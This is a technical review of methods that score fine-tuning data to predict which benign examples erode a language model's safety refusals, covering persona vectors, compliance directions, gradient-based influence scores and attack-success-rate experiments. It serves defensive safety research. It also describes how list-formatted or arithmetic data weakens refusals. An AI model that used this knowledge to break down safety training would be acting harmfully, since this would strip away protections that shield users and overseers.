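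*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how this could happen. Fine-tuning changes weights, not activations, but a simple LoRA adapter can learn to add the same vector $b$ to the activations at every token. If $b$ is a multiple of the trait direction, training has the same effect as manually steering the model towards the trait. Real fine-tuning may be much messier, and it isn't obvious that recipes and homework questions would push a model towards evil at all.

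### Making a persona vector

A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations when its answers show a trait and when they don't. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, credit the idea to Chen and colleagues and apply it to 53 traits.

The appendix of *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes the original method for building a trait vector. A strong language model writes five pairs of system prompts, which are instructions that come before a user's question. One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and the other discourages it. The strong model also writes a scoring guide and forty questions, half to build the vector and half to test it. The model under study then answers each question ten times under each prompt. For the trait "evil", one question asks what to do with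 a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash, and an evil answer might be to keep the cash and return the wallet. Finally, a judge model discards answers that don't match their prompt, such as kind advice where the prompt asked for malice.

Let $h_\ell(u,a)$ be the average activation at layer $\ell$ over the tokens of an answer $a$ to a request $u$. If $D^+$ holds the answers that show the trait and $D^-$ the answers that don't, the persona vector is

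$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{(u,a)\in D^+} h_\ell(u,a)\; -\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{(u,a)\in D^-} h_\ell(u,a)$$

If activations had only two entries, and evil answers averaged (5, 6) and ordinary ones (2, 2), the vector would be (3, 4). Its length is 5, so scaling it to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). A training answer with the activation (1, 2) then has a projection of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) tests whether other directions work as well as persona vectors for steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations while it writes. The paper covers four traits and five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, and compares each persona vector with two controls of the same strength. One control is a random direction. The other is the same difference recomputed after flipping each answer's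 label (trait or no trait) with probability one half, which keeps the data but destroys the contrast. Over three seeds, both controls changed the trait scores very little, while the persona vectors had effects three to ten times as large.

These controls show that adding the vector produces the trait. Scoring data assumes the reverse, that a text's projection onto the vector measures how much of the trait the text contains. This assumption could be false even if the vector works well for steering.

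The choice of judge seems to matter little. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced the judge with a model from another company, the new vectors had cosines of at least 0.93 with the old ones. The way of eliciting the trait matters much more. They built three vectors for evil, from character descriptions, dialogues and short stories, and the cosine between any two was below 0.5. All three made the model more evil when added, which is enough for steering. But directions more than 60 degrees apart can rank the same training examples quite differently, so "the projection onto evil" is not one well-defined score. (These were base models, which have had no post-training and don't reliably follow system prompts. Vectors from chat models may agree better.)

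Safety training can also prevent the extraction of a trait vector. Zeng and colleagues could not build an evil vector for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, because the model refused to write evil answers when the system prompt contained the word "evil". They extracted a vector from a fine-tuned variant instead, and it still worked in the original model. Scoring data this way may therefore be hardest for the models that refuse most firmly.

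The last choice is which layer to use. According to Beckmann and Butlin, steering works best in a narrow band of central layers and has almost no effect in late ones. The best layer can also depend on the trait. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) follow earlier work in using layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B for sycophancy but layer 16 for hallucination. For the 14-billion-parameter version, they scaled these layer numbers to the deeper network, and they acknowledge that the resulting layers may not be the best ones. Zeng and colleagues estimate that trying every candidate layer and steering strength takes around 10 GPU-hours per trait.

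### Subtracting the model's own answer

There are two ways to turn the vector into a score, and Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, compare them. Raw projection, which they call Vector Filter, uses only the training answer $a$:

$$\text{raw}(u,a) = v_\ell^\top h_\ell(u,a)$$

Projection difference also uses $\hat a$, the answer the model itself gives to the same request before fine-tuning:

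$$\text{diff}(u,a) = v_\ell^\top \left[ h_\ell(u,a) - h_\ell(u,\hat a) \right]$$

The two can rank examples in opposite orders. Suppose the trait is sycophancy. Example A is a gushing birthday message, much like the one the model would write anyway. Example B is mild praise for a business plan that the model would have criticised.

| Example | Training answer (raw projection) | Model's own answer | Projection difference |
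|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 |

Raw projection ranks A first because its text is more sycophantic. Projection difference ranks B first, and should better predict what training will change. Fine-tuning moves the model from the answers it would give towards the answers in the data, and on A its answers are already close to those in the data. Kowal and colleagues also argue that raw projection can be high for examples that would change the model little. They derive both formulas from influence functions by a series of approximations.

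Subtracting the projection of the model's own answer fits Fraser and colleagues' finding that training on a model's own answers does much less damage. If the model gives those same answers again, every projection difference is zero, whereas raw projection doesn't reflect whether the answers came from the model. Subtracting probably also removes some noise, because a question about crime affects the activations throughout even a careful answer, and both answers follow the same question.

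Projection difference also has weaknesses. If the model's answers are sampled at random, an unusual one can shift the score. The training answer and the model's own answer may also differ mainly in length or layout. If the trait direction partly reflects those features, a terse answer could be mistaken for a difference in the trait.

Generating answers takes most of the time, because a model can process a finished training answer in a single forward pass but must write its own one token at a time. Kowal and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 examples. Raw projection took 57 seconds, projection difference 142 seconds and influence functions 1,161 seconds, excluding the curvature computation that influence functions need beforehand. At these rates, scoring the 52,000 examples in Alpaca would take about 50 minutes by raw projection and two hours by projection difference. Either is worth the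 time if it avoids training a model that turns out to no longer refuse.

### A direction for compliance

An evil or sycophancy vector is at best an indirect measure of refusals. Zhang and colleagues, in *DataShield*, use a direction that runs from refusals to compliant answers. They take 100 harmful requests, each with one harmful answer and one refusal, and subtract the averages:

$$c_\ell = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} h_\ell(u_i, a_i^{\text{harmful}}) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} h_\ell(u_i, a_i^{\text{refusal}})$$

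This compliance direction is computed with the persona-vector formula but does not represent a character trait, so if it predicts safety erosion, that is not evidence that the evil or sycophancy directions would too. It is closer to two-sided anchoring, with activations in place of gradients. Since the answers come from an existing dataset, the model doesn't have to write anything harmful, which avoids the problem Zeng and colleagues had with gpt-oss-20b.

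Harmful answers differ from refusals in content as well as compliance, so the direction might only detect harmful text. To check, Zhang and colleagues paired both harmful and harmless requests with compliant answers and with refusals, using Llama-3-8B. The projection separated compliant answers from refusals for both kinds of request. In the middle layers, the direction was also almost at right angles to one that separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

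They choose the layer with a compliance-aware score, which measures how cleanly the two groups of answers separate along the direction:

$$\text{CAS}(\ell) = \frac{c_\ell^\top S_{\text{between}}\, c_\ell}{c_\ell^\top (S_{\text{between}} + S_{\text{within}})\, c_\ell}$$

$S_{\text{between}}$ measures the spread between the average harmful answer and the average refusal, and $S_{\text{within}}$ measures the spread inside each group. Suppose there are two harmful answers, with projections of 3 and 5, and two refusals, with projections of −3 and −5. The group averages are 4 and −4, the spread between groups is 2 × (16 + 16) = 64 and the spread within them is 4, so the score is 64/(64 + 4), or 0.94. A score near 1 means the groups hardly overlap. For this step alone, Zhang and colleagues use the activation at the last token of each answer instead of the average, after standardising the activations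 so that layers are comparable. The highest-scoring layers were 14 in Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and 19 in Qwen2.5-7B.

The score for a training example, which they call the compliance shift score, is then the projection difference along this direction, with $c_\ell$ scaled to length 1:

$$\text{CSS}(u,a) = c_\ell^\top \left[ h_\ell(u,a) - h_\ell(u,\hat a) \right]$$

To save time, Zhang and colleagues don't generate $\hat a$. They replace its average activation with the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model would begin to answer. That activation may contain some information about whether the model is about to refuse, but much less about what it would write.

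The shortcut could undo the benefit of subtracting. If the last prompt token projects to 0.2 along the compliance direction for both examples A and B, and the other numbers are the same as before, the scores become 1.8 and 0.3. This ranks A first again, as in raw projection. The model would answer most prompts in Alpaca and Dolly without refusing, so their last-token projections may well be similar, in which case the shortcut subtracts nearly the same amount from every raw projection.

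To justify the shortcut, Zhang and colleagues computed the average score for sets of acceptances and refusals from seven collections of prompts, and compared each average with a compliance rating from GPT-4. The correlation was above 0.9 in all three models. But for Alpaca and Dolly, the answers were stock phrases such as "Absolutely! I'd be delighted", which are easy to tell from refusals. The method has to rank the real answers in these datasets against each other, and nearly all of those are acceptances. A more useful check would compare the shortcut with the full formula on each example.

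### Similarity to reference examples

Two other methods use activations but compare each example with a set of reference examples, without first defining a trait. The simpler is representation matching, which He and colleagues tested alongside their gradient scores. They take the final-layer activation at the last token of each answer, then pick the benign examples with the highest cosine similarity to each harmful reference example. Like gradient similarity computed only against harmful answers, this score can be high because examples share a topic or layout. The final layer is also an odd place to measure a disposition, since steering has little effect in late layers.

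LARF, the method in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, does subtract. Li and colleagues average the activations of harmful answers to get $r_{\text{unsafe}}$ and those of refusals of the same requests to get $r_{\text{safe}}$, in both cases at the end-of-text token. An example with activation $r$ scores

$$\cos(r, r_{\text{unsafe}}) - \cos(r, r_{\text{safe}}) = \frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert}\cdot\left(\frac{r_{\text{unsafe}}}{\lVert r_{\text{unsafe}}\rVert} - \frac{r_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert r_{\text{safe}}\rVert}\right)$$

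The right side follows from the definition of the cosine and shows that LARF is similar to a raw projection onto a compliance direction. However, LARF discards the sizes of the activations, uses a single token, and compares similarity to two groups of examples, whereas the compliance shift score measures movement along a line. LARF also ignores the model's own answer, a limitation it shares with raw projection.

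To find the best layer, Li and colleagues scale the weights of one layer at a time up or down by 10% or 20%, and count how many harmless but suspicious-sounding requests the model refuses. They choose the layer where the count changes most, which was layer 13 in both Llama models and layer 18 in Qwen2.5-7B. This test is more direct than the compliance-aware score because it measures refusals themselves, but it requires generating answers again for every layer and every change. The chosen layers are each one below those that Zhang and colleagues chose, though this gap may only reflect different ways of counting layers. Either way, the agreement is reassuring because the two procedures have little in common. Once the layer is known, scoring all of Alpaca takes about half an hour.

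### What a trait projection takes for granted

A projection reduces an answer to one number, which works only if the trait increases steadily along a straight line. *Neural Transparency* (2025) tested this with system prompts written to show a trait to different degrees. A straight line explained 73% to 90% of the variation for five traits, including toxicity, but about 56% for sycophancy and only 34% for hallucination. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), the sycophancy direction barely distinguished advice that pushed back against the user from advice that didn't, scoring 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

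Evil may also be several traits rather than one. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted evil answers into types, such as harm as a means to an end and harm for pleasure, and found that vectors built in different ways produced different mixtures of these types. Beckmann and Butlin note that persona vectors are not orthogonal and that fine-tuning shifts several at once, so a high projection onto evil could partly reflect other traits.

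The person scoring the data also has to pick the right trait in advance. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on data that teach sycophancy or hallucination, then measured the ASR on HarmBench. In some runs they added the trait's persona vector to the activations during training and removed it afterwards, which is meant to reduce how much training shifts the weights toward the trait. The figures are percentages, and those for runs with the vector use the highest strength they tried.

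| Model | Sycophancy data | Same, vector added | Hallucination data | Same, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2 | 11.9 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 14 | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 48 | 91.2 | 6.3 |

The hallucination data left all three models far less safe than the sycophancy data did. Adding the hallucination vector during training prevented most of that difference, although the models still made things up at least 70% of the time. Adding the sycophancy vector had small effects in no consistent direction. Hallucination therefore seems more relevant to refusals than sycophancy does, possibly because a model that learns to invent facts is learning to answer when it should decline.

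These results come from single runs on data designed to teach a bad trait, and the two datasets may differ in other ways. The benchmarks also disagreed, as the two Qwen models still complied with between a quarter and two fifths of unsafe requests on XSTest at the higher vector strengths. Despite these limitations, a sycophancy score may be a poor guide to safety erosion even where it measures sycophancy well.

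Finally, the direction has to keep representing the same trait while the model trains. Persona vectors seem fairly durable. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that vectors from early in pretraining could still steer OLMo-3 after all of its post-training, which is a far bigger change than a typical fine-tuning run. In a second model, Apertus-8B, however, most of the early vectors for evil had almost stopped working. The direction that controls refusals may be less stable. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025), it drifted in all three models during ten passes over ordinary dialogue and reasoning data, most of all early in training.

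*RefusalGuard* (2026) distinguishes two ways refusals can weaken. Harmful requests may stop producing activations in the region that leads to a refusal, or the region itself may move. A projection along a fixed direction suits the first case but can miss the second. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* shows how much the original model's activations can understate a shift. Along an axis between the usual helpful assistant and other characters, the answers of one fine-tuned advice model had shifted by only 0.06 standard deviations in the original model's activations, but by 0.63 in the fine-tuned model's own. Every score described here uses the original model's activations, because the fine-tuned model does not exist before training.

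## How the two scores are related in theory

Kowal and colleagues derive projection difference from a gradient-based score in a few steps, although gradient scores concern a model's weights and trait projections concern its activations. If every step were exact, the two scores would rank any dataset the same way, and there would be no reason to compute gradients. But only one step is exact, and the last two are closer to analogies.

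### From an influence function to a projection

The derivation starts with an influence function, which estimates how a trained model's behaviour would change if one training example $z$ counted slightly more. If $\phi(\theta)$ is a number that measures the behaviour, the influence of $z$ is

$$-\nabla_\theta \phi^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how the loss curves. The inverse of $H$ shrinks the estimated change in directions where the loss curves steeply, because moving the weights in those directions would raise the loss on the other training examples.

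Researchers usually take the loss on a test answer as $\phi$, but the result can then depend on incidental words in that answer. In one example from Kowal and colleagues, a fine-tuned model answers a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, and mentions identity checks, privacy and free-speech law along the way. The standard influence function gave the most weight to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food. Kowal and colleagues therefore replaced the loss with the activation along a trait direction $v$ on a test input $x$:

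$$\phi(\theta) = v^\top h(x;\theta)$$

This version is called Concept Influence. For the same answer, with the evil direction as $v$, it gave the most weight to data about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

The table shows the steps from there to the two projection scores. As before, $z$ consists of a request $u$ and an answer $a$, and $\hat a$ is the model's own answer.

| Step | Resulting score | Kind of step |
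|---|---|---|
| Start with Concept Influence | $-\nabla_\theta\phi^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(z)$ | Approximation |
| Replace $H$ with the identity | $-\nabla_\theta\phi^\top \nabla_\theta\ell(z)$ | Approximation |
| Write both gradients in terms of activations | $-v^\top M\, \nabla_h\ell(z)$ | Exact |
| Replace $M$ with the identity | $-v^\top \nabla_h\ell(z)$ | Approximation, possibly a poor one |
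| Replace the loss gradient with an activation difference | $v^\top[h(u,a)-h(u,\hat a)]$ (projection difference) | Heuristic |
| Drop the model's own answer | $v^\top h(u,a)$ (raw projection) | Heuristic |

The minus sign is needed because training goes against the gradient. Without it, a high score would mark data that reduce the trait. Kowal and colleagues include the minus sign in their general formula but omit it from the formula for Concept Influence. They omit it again when they replace the loss gradient with an activation difference. The two omissions cancel, so projection difference is correctly positive for data that should increase the trait.

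Replacing the Hessian with the identity ignores curvature. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, found that better approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores, though only in small networks that classify images of digits. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small language models with and without sentences that contain a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether influence functions could find those sentences. The identity was consistently the weakest of the three options they tried, although they cite fine-tuning experiments in which it often matched a more elaborate one. This simplification matters less for safety erosion, because two-sided anchoring and the other gradient scores estimate the effect of a training step, which doesn't require the Hessian.

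The next step uses the chain rule. Let $J(x)$ be the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the rate at which each entry of the activation on input $x$ changes with each weight. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\phi = J(x)^\top v \qquad\text{and}\qquad \nabla_\theta\ell(z) = J(z)^\top\, \nabla_h\ell(z)$$

where $\nabla_h\ell(z)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations instead of the weights. Multiplying the two expressions produces the matrix $M = J(x)\,J(z)^\top$. The second equation misses the weights in later layers, but those weights can't affect activations at the chosen layer, so they would drop out of the product anyway. The step is exact if $h$ contains the activations at every token. Persona vectors use an average over tokens, which loses some of this information.

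### How training on one input carries over to another

Suppose the model takes one training step on $z$ at learning rate $\eta$. The activation on another input $x$ then changes by approximately

$$\Delta h(x) \approx \eta\, M d, \qquad d = -\nabla_h\ell(z)$$

Here $d$ is the change in activation that would lower the loss on the training example, and $M$ converts it into the resulting change in activation on the other input. Replacing $M$ with the identity assumes that if training moves the activation on a recipe in some direction, it moves the activation on a robbery request in the same direction.

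A small example shows what can go wrong. Let the activation have two entries, one for compliance and one for writing in lists, and let

$$v = (1, 0), \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Training example | Needed change $d$ | Projection $v^\top d$ | Gradient score $v^\top M d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | (0.2, 1.0) | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.1 |

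Projection ranks A first because B requires little change along $v$. The gradient score ranks B first because, with this $M$, teaching the model to write lists on one input also makes it more compliant on another. The order flips once the off-diagonal entries of $M$ exceed 0.6. Such a link could explain why He and colleagues found so many list-style answers among the most damaging examples, even though writing a list is unrelated to evil.

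For some simple models, $M$ is easy to work out. If the only trainable weights are a vector added to the activations at every token, as in the simple LoRA adapter that Beckmann and Butlin describe, $M$ is the identity and this step loses nothing. If the trainable weights form a single matrix $W$ that turns an incoming vector $c$ into the activation $h = Wc$, then

$$M = \left(c(x)\cdot c(z)\right) I$$

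This is a multiple of the identity, but the multiple depends on how similar the two incoming vectors are, so each example's projection would need to be weighted by that example's similarity to the harmful requests. When many layers train at once, $M$ can also mix directions, as it does in the example with lists.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on the inputs in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, an ICML workshop paper. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on insecure code or risky financial advice, and measured how the activations on training prompts and on separate test prompts changed. The more a test prompt's original activations overlapped with those of the training prompts, the more similar their shifts were. At the last prompt token in a middle layer, this overlap explained 84% of the variation in how similar the shifts were, compared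 with 3% for overlap with random directions. It explained only 26% in the last layer, and 25% in the middle layer when they averaged over the prompt's tokens. This is indirect evidence for benign data, because the training data were harmful and the comparison covers activations, not weight updates. But it suggests that carry-over varies a lot between inputs, which a projection does not account for.

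$M$ is a form of neural tangent kernel, which theorists use to study how training on one input affects a model's output on another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives an equation with the same structure for the probabilities of a model's output tokens. Using a kernel computed before training only makes sense if it stays roughly constant during training. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested 14 language tasks and found that fine-tuning often behaves this way when the task is framed as predicting a missing word. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites a looser result, that in large language models the relative influence of one input on others stays roughly stable.

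But *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) objects that earlier work only assumed that a model stays close enough to its starting point for such approximations to hold. To keep the model close, it adds a penalty for moving away. A company fine-tuning on its own data may not use such a penalty, and a long run is more likely to break the assumption than a short one.

### From a loss gradient to a difference between answers

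At the model's output, training pushes the logits exactly in the direction of the training answer minus the model's own prediction. Let $q$ hold the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token, and let $p$ have a 1 for the token in the training answer and 0 everywhere else. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is $q - p$, so training pushes the logits along $p - q$. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) uses this expression to describe how training on one input changes predictions on another. The expression also confirms that projection difference should subtract the value for the model's own answer from the value for the training answer.

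In a hidden layer the correspondence is much looser. The exact push there is $p - q$ backpropagated through all the later layers, whereas projection difference compares the activations of two finished texts. If a training answer begins "Of course" where the model would have written "Certainly", the activations may be almost identical although the loss gradient is large. Conversely, if the model is about equally likely to give two very different answers, the activations can differ a lot even though the training answer was already fairly probable.

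Kowal and colleagues describe the loss gradient and the activation difference as approximately proportional. This preserves the ranking of examples only if the constant of proportionality is about the same for all of them, which the derivation does not guarantee. For example, short answers tend to have large gradients but need not have large activation differences.

The substitution also switches from the fine-tuned model to the original one. An influence function uses the weights after fine-tuning, while projection difference compares the data with the original model's answers. This switch makes projection difference useful for prediction, but the derivation doesn't justify it.

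Dropping the model's own answer is safe only if that answer's projection is about the same for every request. This condition seems more plausible for evil, which an ordinary assistant rarely shows, than for sycophancy. Kowal and colleagues suggest that subtracting that projection helps with sycophancy because the original model is already somewhat sycophantic.

### How well the scores agree in practice

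Kowal and colleagues also measured the correlations between the scores on four datasets in which half the examples were misaligned. Raw projection, projection difference and Concept Influence all use the trait direction, and they nearly always correlated more strongly with each other than the two projections did with ordinary influence functions. Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions both use gradients and the same approximation of the Hessian, but their correlation was only 0.37 to 0.45, except on the medical-advice data. What a score measures therefore seems to matter more than whether it uses gradients.

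These correlations may overstate how well the scores agree on benign data, which have no misaligned half. If two scores both separate the misaligned half of a dataset from the rest, they will correlate even if they order the examples within each half quite differently.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 scores on more ordinary data, including mathematics, code and reading comprehension, using seven models with up to eight billion parameters. Scores based on gradients agreed only weakly with scores based on activations, and the pattern was much the same across models. None of the 12 scores uses a trait direction, so the study compares gradients with activations in general, not with persona-vector projection specifically.

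Schoenegger and Roth argue that two scores can agree on which of two examples matters more even when their full rankings barely correlate. Their test of this is too generous. For each query it fits a weight that can be negative, so a score that ranks the examples in exactly reverse order counts as a perfect predictor. Even so, gradient scores and internal-state scores each predicted how the other ordered a pair at most 65% of the time, where chance is 50%. Kendall's rank correlation is the share of pairs on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree, so 65% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. A company that used projections to shortlist data for a gradient score could easily discard the examples it was looking for.

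### Scores that combine gradients and activations

Concept Influence uses both the trait direction and the gradients, but it is no faster than an ordinary influence function. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds, about eight times as long as projection difference, not counting the time needed to approximate the Hessian. Kowal and colleagues computed that approximation from 5,000 training examples and can reuse it for other trait directions if the model and data stay the same.

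A more basic obstacle to using Concept Influence as a predictor is that Kowal and colleagues took their test inputs from the fine-tuned model, choosing the answers that a judge rated highest for the trait. Those answers exist only after fine-tuning, so anyone who has them already knows what it did. A version for prediction would have to use the original model, perhaps with a fixed list of harmful requests as the test inputs.

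Representation-gradient tracing (RepT) scores training examples without using weight gradients. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) represent each example by two vectors joined end to end: the activation at the last token of the prompt, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the answer. The score is the cosine between the joined vector of a training example and that of a harmful test answer.

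The single-matrix model above helps to explain this choice. In that model, the inner product of two examples' weight gradients is

$$\langle \nabla_W\ell(z),\, \nabla_W\ell(z')\rangle = \left(c(z)\cdot c(z')\right)\left(\nabla_h\ell(z)\cdot\nabla_h\ell(z')\right)$$

The first factor compares what the model has read, and the second compares how its activations need to change. RepT uses similar quantities but in effect adds them instead of multiplying them, so an example can score high when only one of them is high. If the activations are much larger than the gradients, the cosine will depend mostly on the prompts.

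Li, Zhao and colleagues tested RepT by mixing openly harmful examples into Alpaca and fine-tuning three models on the mixture. Between 98% and 100% of RepT's 100 highest-ranked examples were harmful, compared with 43% to 56% for LESS, the best of the gradient methods they tried. However, models' activations separate harmful requests from harmless ones quite well, so the similarity between harmful prompts could account for much of RepT's success. That similarity would not help to rank benign examples, whose requests are all harmless.

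### When the rankings should match

The two rankings can match even if $M$ isn't the identity. A gradient score is a projection of $d$ onto $M^\top v$ instead of $v$, so the rankings match if $M^\top v$ points the same way as $v$ and has about the same length for every training example. In the example with lists, $M^\top v$ is (1, 0.9), which is 42 degrees away from $v$. If $v$ were (1, 1) instead, $M$ would only stretch it by a factor of 1.9, and both scores would rank B first.

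This condition is more likely to hold when the training data resemble the test inputs. Kowal and colleagues similarly conclude from their retraining experiments that projections work well when the training and test data are similar, and that gradient-based methods are more robust when they differ substantially. They differ substantially when benign data erode safety, which makes it a hard case for projections, because the model trains on recipes and arithmetic but is tested on harmful requests.

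Whether the two scores rank examples similarly also depends on the choice of direction. GradShield multiplies an example's gradient by the gradient of $S$, the model's preference for "I" over "Sure" as its first token. Apart from the contribution of later layers, this equals Concept Influence with the identity in place of the Hessian and $v = -\nabla_h S$, the direction in which moving the activations makes a refusal less likely. The compliance direction in *DataShield* estimates a similar direction from average activations, so its rankings have a reasonable chance of matching those of a gradient score. An evil or sycophancy vector may point in a very different direction, and its rankings could then differ even if $M$ were exactly the identity.

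## Experiments that train on the highest- and lowest-scored benign examples

Researchers usually test a score only at its extremes. They fine-tune separate copies of a model on the highest-scored, lowest-scored and randomly chosen examples, then compare the copies' attack success rates (ASRs).

Alpaca has 52,000 examples, so training on the top and bottom 1,000 leaves 96% of the ranking untested. A score that ranked the other 50,000 at random would do as well in this test as one that ranked them perfectly. But filtering out the riskiest fifth of Alpaca requires a sound ranking of the top 10,400 examples, not just the top 1,000. When Wang and colleagues tested whole rankings, their results conflicted with some of those below.

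### A hundred examples at a time

He et al. ran this test in 2024 on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had an attack success rate (ASR) of zero on 520 harmful requests before fine-tuning. They trained all of the model's weights on 100 examples for five passes, and repeated each run with five random seeds. The table gives the average ASR in per cent, with the standard deviation in brackets where they report it.

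| Dataset | Random 100 | Two-sided anchoring, top 100 | Two-sided anchoring, bottom 100 | Representation matching, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 13.0 (8.6) | 66.5 (5.5) | 3.8 (1.3) | 71.0 (2.0) |
| Dolly | 8.2 (5.0) | 53.3 (17.4) | 17.5 (12.0) | 31.8 (6.0) |
| GSM8K | 41.0 (17.5) | 53.4 (4.0) | 19.4 (16.0) | 18.3 |

On Alpaca, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples selected with either score did about as much damage as fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful ones, which led to an ASR of 65.8%. One pass over all of Alpaca led to an ASR of only 34.6%. Reddy and colleagues attribute an ASR of over 70% in this experiment to gradients, but that figure is for representation matching, which compares activations. The gap between the two scores on Alpaca is small enough to be due to chance.

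Gradient similarity did better on Dolly, where high scores identified dangerous data, though results varied widely between seeds. Training on the 100 lowest-scored Dolly examples did no less damage than training on random ones, so low scores did not identify safe data.

On GSM8K, representation matching ranked the examples backwards. Training on its top 100 led to an ASR of 18.3%, while training on its bottom 100 led to 47.3%. He and colleagues suggest that activations are a noisy guide because they don't correspond to the changes that training makes to a model's weights. The choice of token may also contribute, since GSM8K answers end with a number and a score based on the last token may compare little more than those numbers.

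The gradient ranking worked on GSM8K, and avoiding the riskiest problems made little difference to accuracy. Accuracy on new arithmetic problems rose from 18.4% to 21.0% after training on either the 100 highest-scored problems or 100 random ones, and to 19.2% after training on the 100 lowest-scored.

Two-sided anchoring works because of the subtraction. Without it, fine-tuning on the top 100 examples from Alpaca led to an ASR of 46.6%, compared with 53.1% for the bottom 100. On Dolly the figures were 4.9% for the top 100 and 47.9% for the bottom 100, so removing the top examples would have discarded the safer data. Li and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem with activations. Without the comparison to refusals, their top 1,000 examples from Alpaca did less damage to Llama-3-8B than with it, and their bottom 1,000 did more.

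The size of the effect also depends on details that have little to do with the data:

- With hate-speech requests as the reference instead of requests about illegal activities, the top 100 led to an ASR of 40.2%.
- A second comparison with the same listed settings gave 54.8% for the top 100 from Alpaca, not 66.5%. It comes without a standard deviation, so it may be a single run.
- Training for one pass instead of five still gave 48.8%. One pass is only five training steps.
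- Halving the batch size in the one-pass runs raised the ASR for the bottom 100 from 7.3% to 23.5%.

The five-step result supports gradient scores, since their derivation assumes that the weights barely move. But the batch-size result means that a company can't assume the lowest-scored examples are safe to train on under every training recipe.

### Lists and sums

He et al. read the examples they had selected and found many lists and calculations. Representation matching selected only lists and bullet points from Alpaca, such as five strategies for staying motivated. Gradient matching selected a wider mixture, including a request to name an animal that can fly. In Dolly, about half of the examples that gradient matching ranked highest had answers that began as a list, including instructions for making tea.

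To test whether the format itself weakened refusals, He and colleagues searched Alpaca for instructions such as "Give a list of" or "Calculate", and trained on 100 random examples of each kind. Lists led to an ASR of 39.4% and mathematics to 56.3%, compared with 13.0% for random examples of any kind. Rewriting the answers in 100 random examples as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start, raised the ASR from 13.0% to 55.5%.

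The rewriting experiment is the most informative of these because it kept the questions and the substance of the answers the same. It supports the idea that a model trained to open with "1." loses its tendency to open with an apology. In the answers that He and colleagues print, the fine-tuned models respond to requests about identity theft and cyberbullying with short numbered lists, which is consistent with this idea.

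However, these results weaken the case for the gradient score. A keyword search for mathematics found examples nearly as damaging as those the gradient score selected (56.3% against 66.5%), and the difference is about the size of the spread between seeds. Later comparisons have mostly left out such simple baselines.

### Compliance projection against gradients

*DataShield*, the June 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues, comes closest to directly comparing gradients with a projection. They scored Alpaca and Dolly examples with their compliance direction and with several older methods, including two-sided anchoring and GradSafe. They then trained Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the top or bottom 1,000 examples from each ranking, using LoRA for three passes over the data. Llama Guard judged the models' answers to three sets of harmful requests.

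The table shows the results on DirectHarm4, one of the three sets. Each pair of numbers gives the ASR in per cent after training on the top 1,000 and the bottom 1,000, in that order. Before fine-tuning, the models' ASRs were between 9.5% and 12.8%.

| Model | Dataset | Compliance projection | LARF | Two-sided anchoring | GradSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Alpaca | 63.8 / 1.5 | 50.5 / 1.3 | 51.3 / 30.0 | 30.5 / 36.5 |
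| Llama-3-8B | Dolly | 91.0 / 2.0 | 81.5 / 9.5 | 79.3 / 55.5 | 77.5 / 65.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | 47.0 / 0.8 | 38.3 / 0.0 | 28.5 / 4.0 | 9.0 / 43.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dolly | 84.8 / 3.3 | 82.8 / 5.5 | 75.8 / 31.5 | 66.0 / 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alpaca | 45.5 / 0.0 | 45.3 / 0.0 | 37.3 / 12.3 | 27.8 / 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Dolly | 83.5 / 10.2 | 76.0 / 19.3 | 72.5 / 46.5 | 53.8 / 54.0 |

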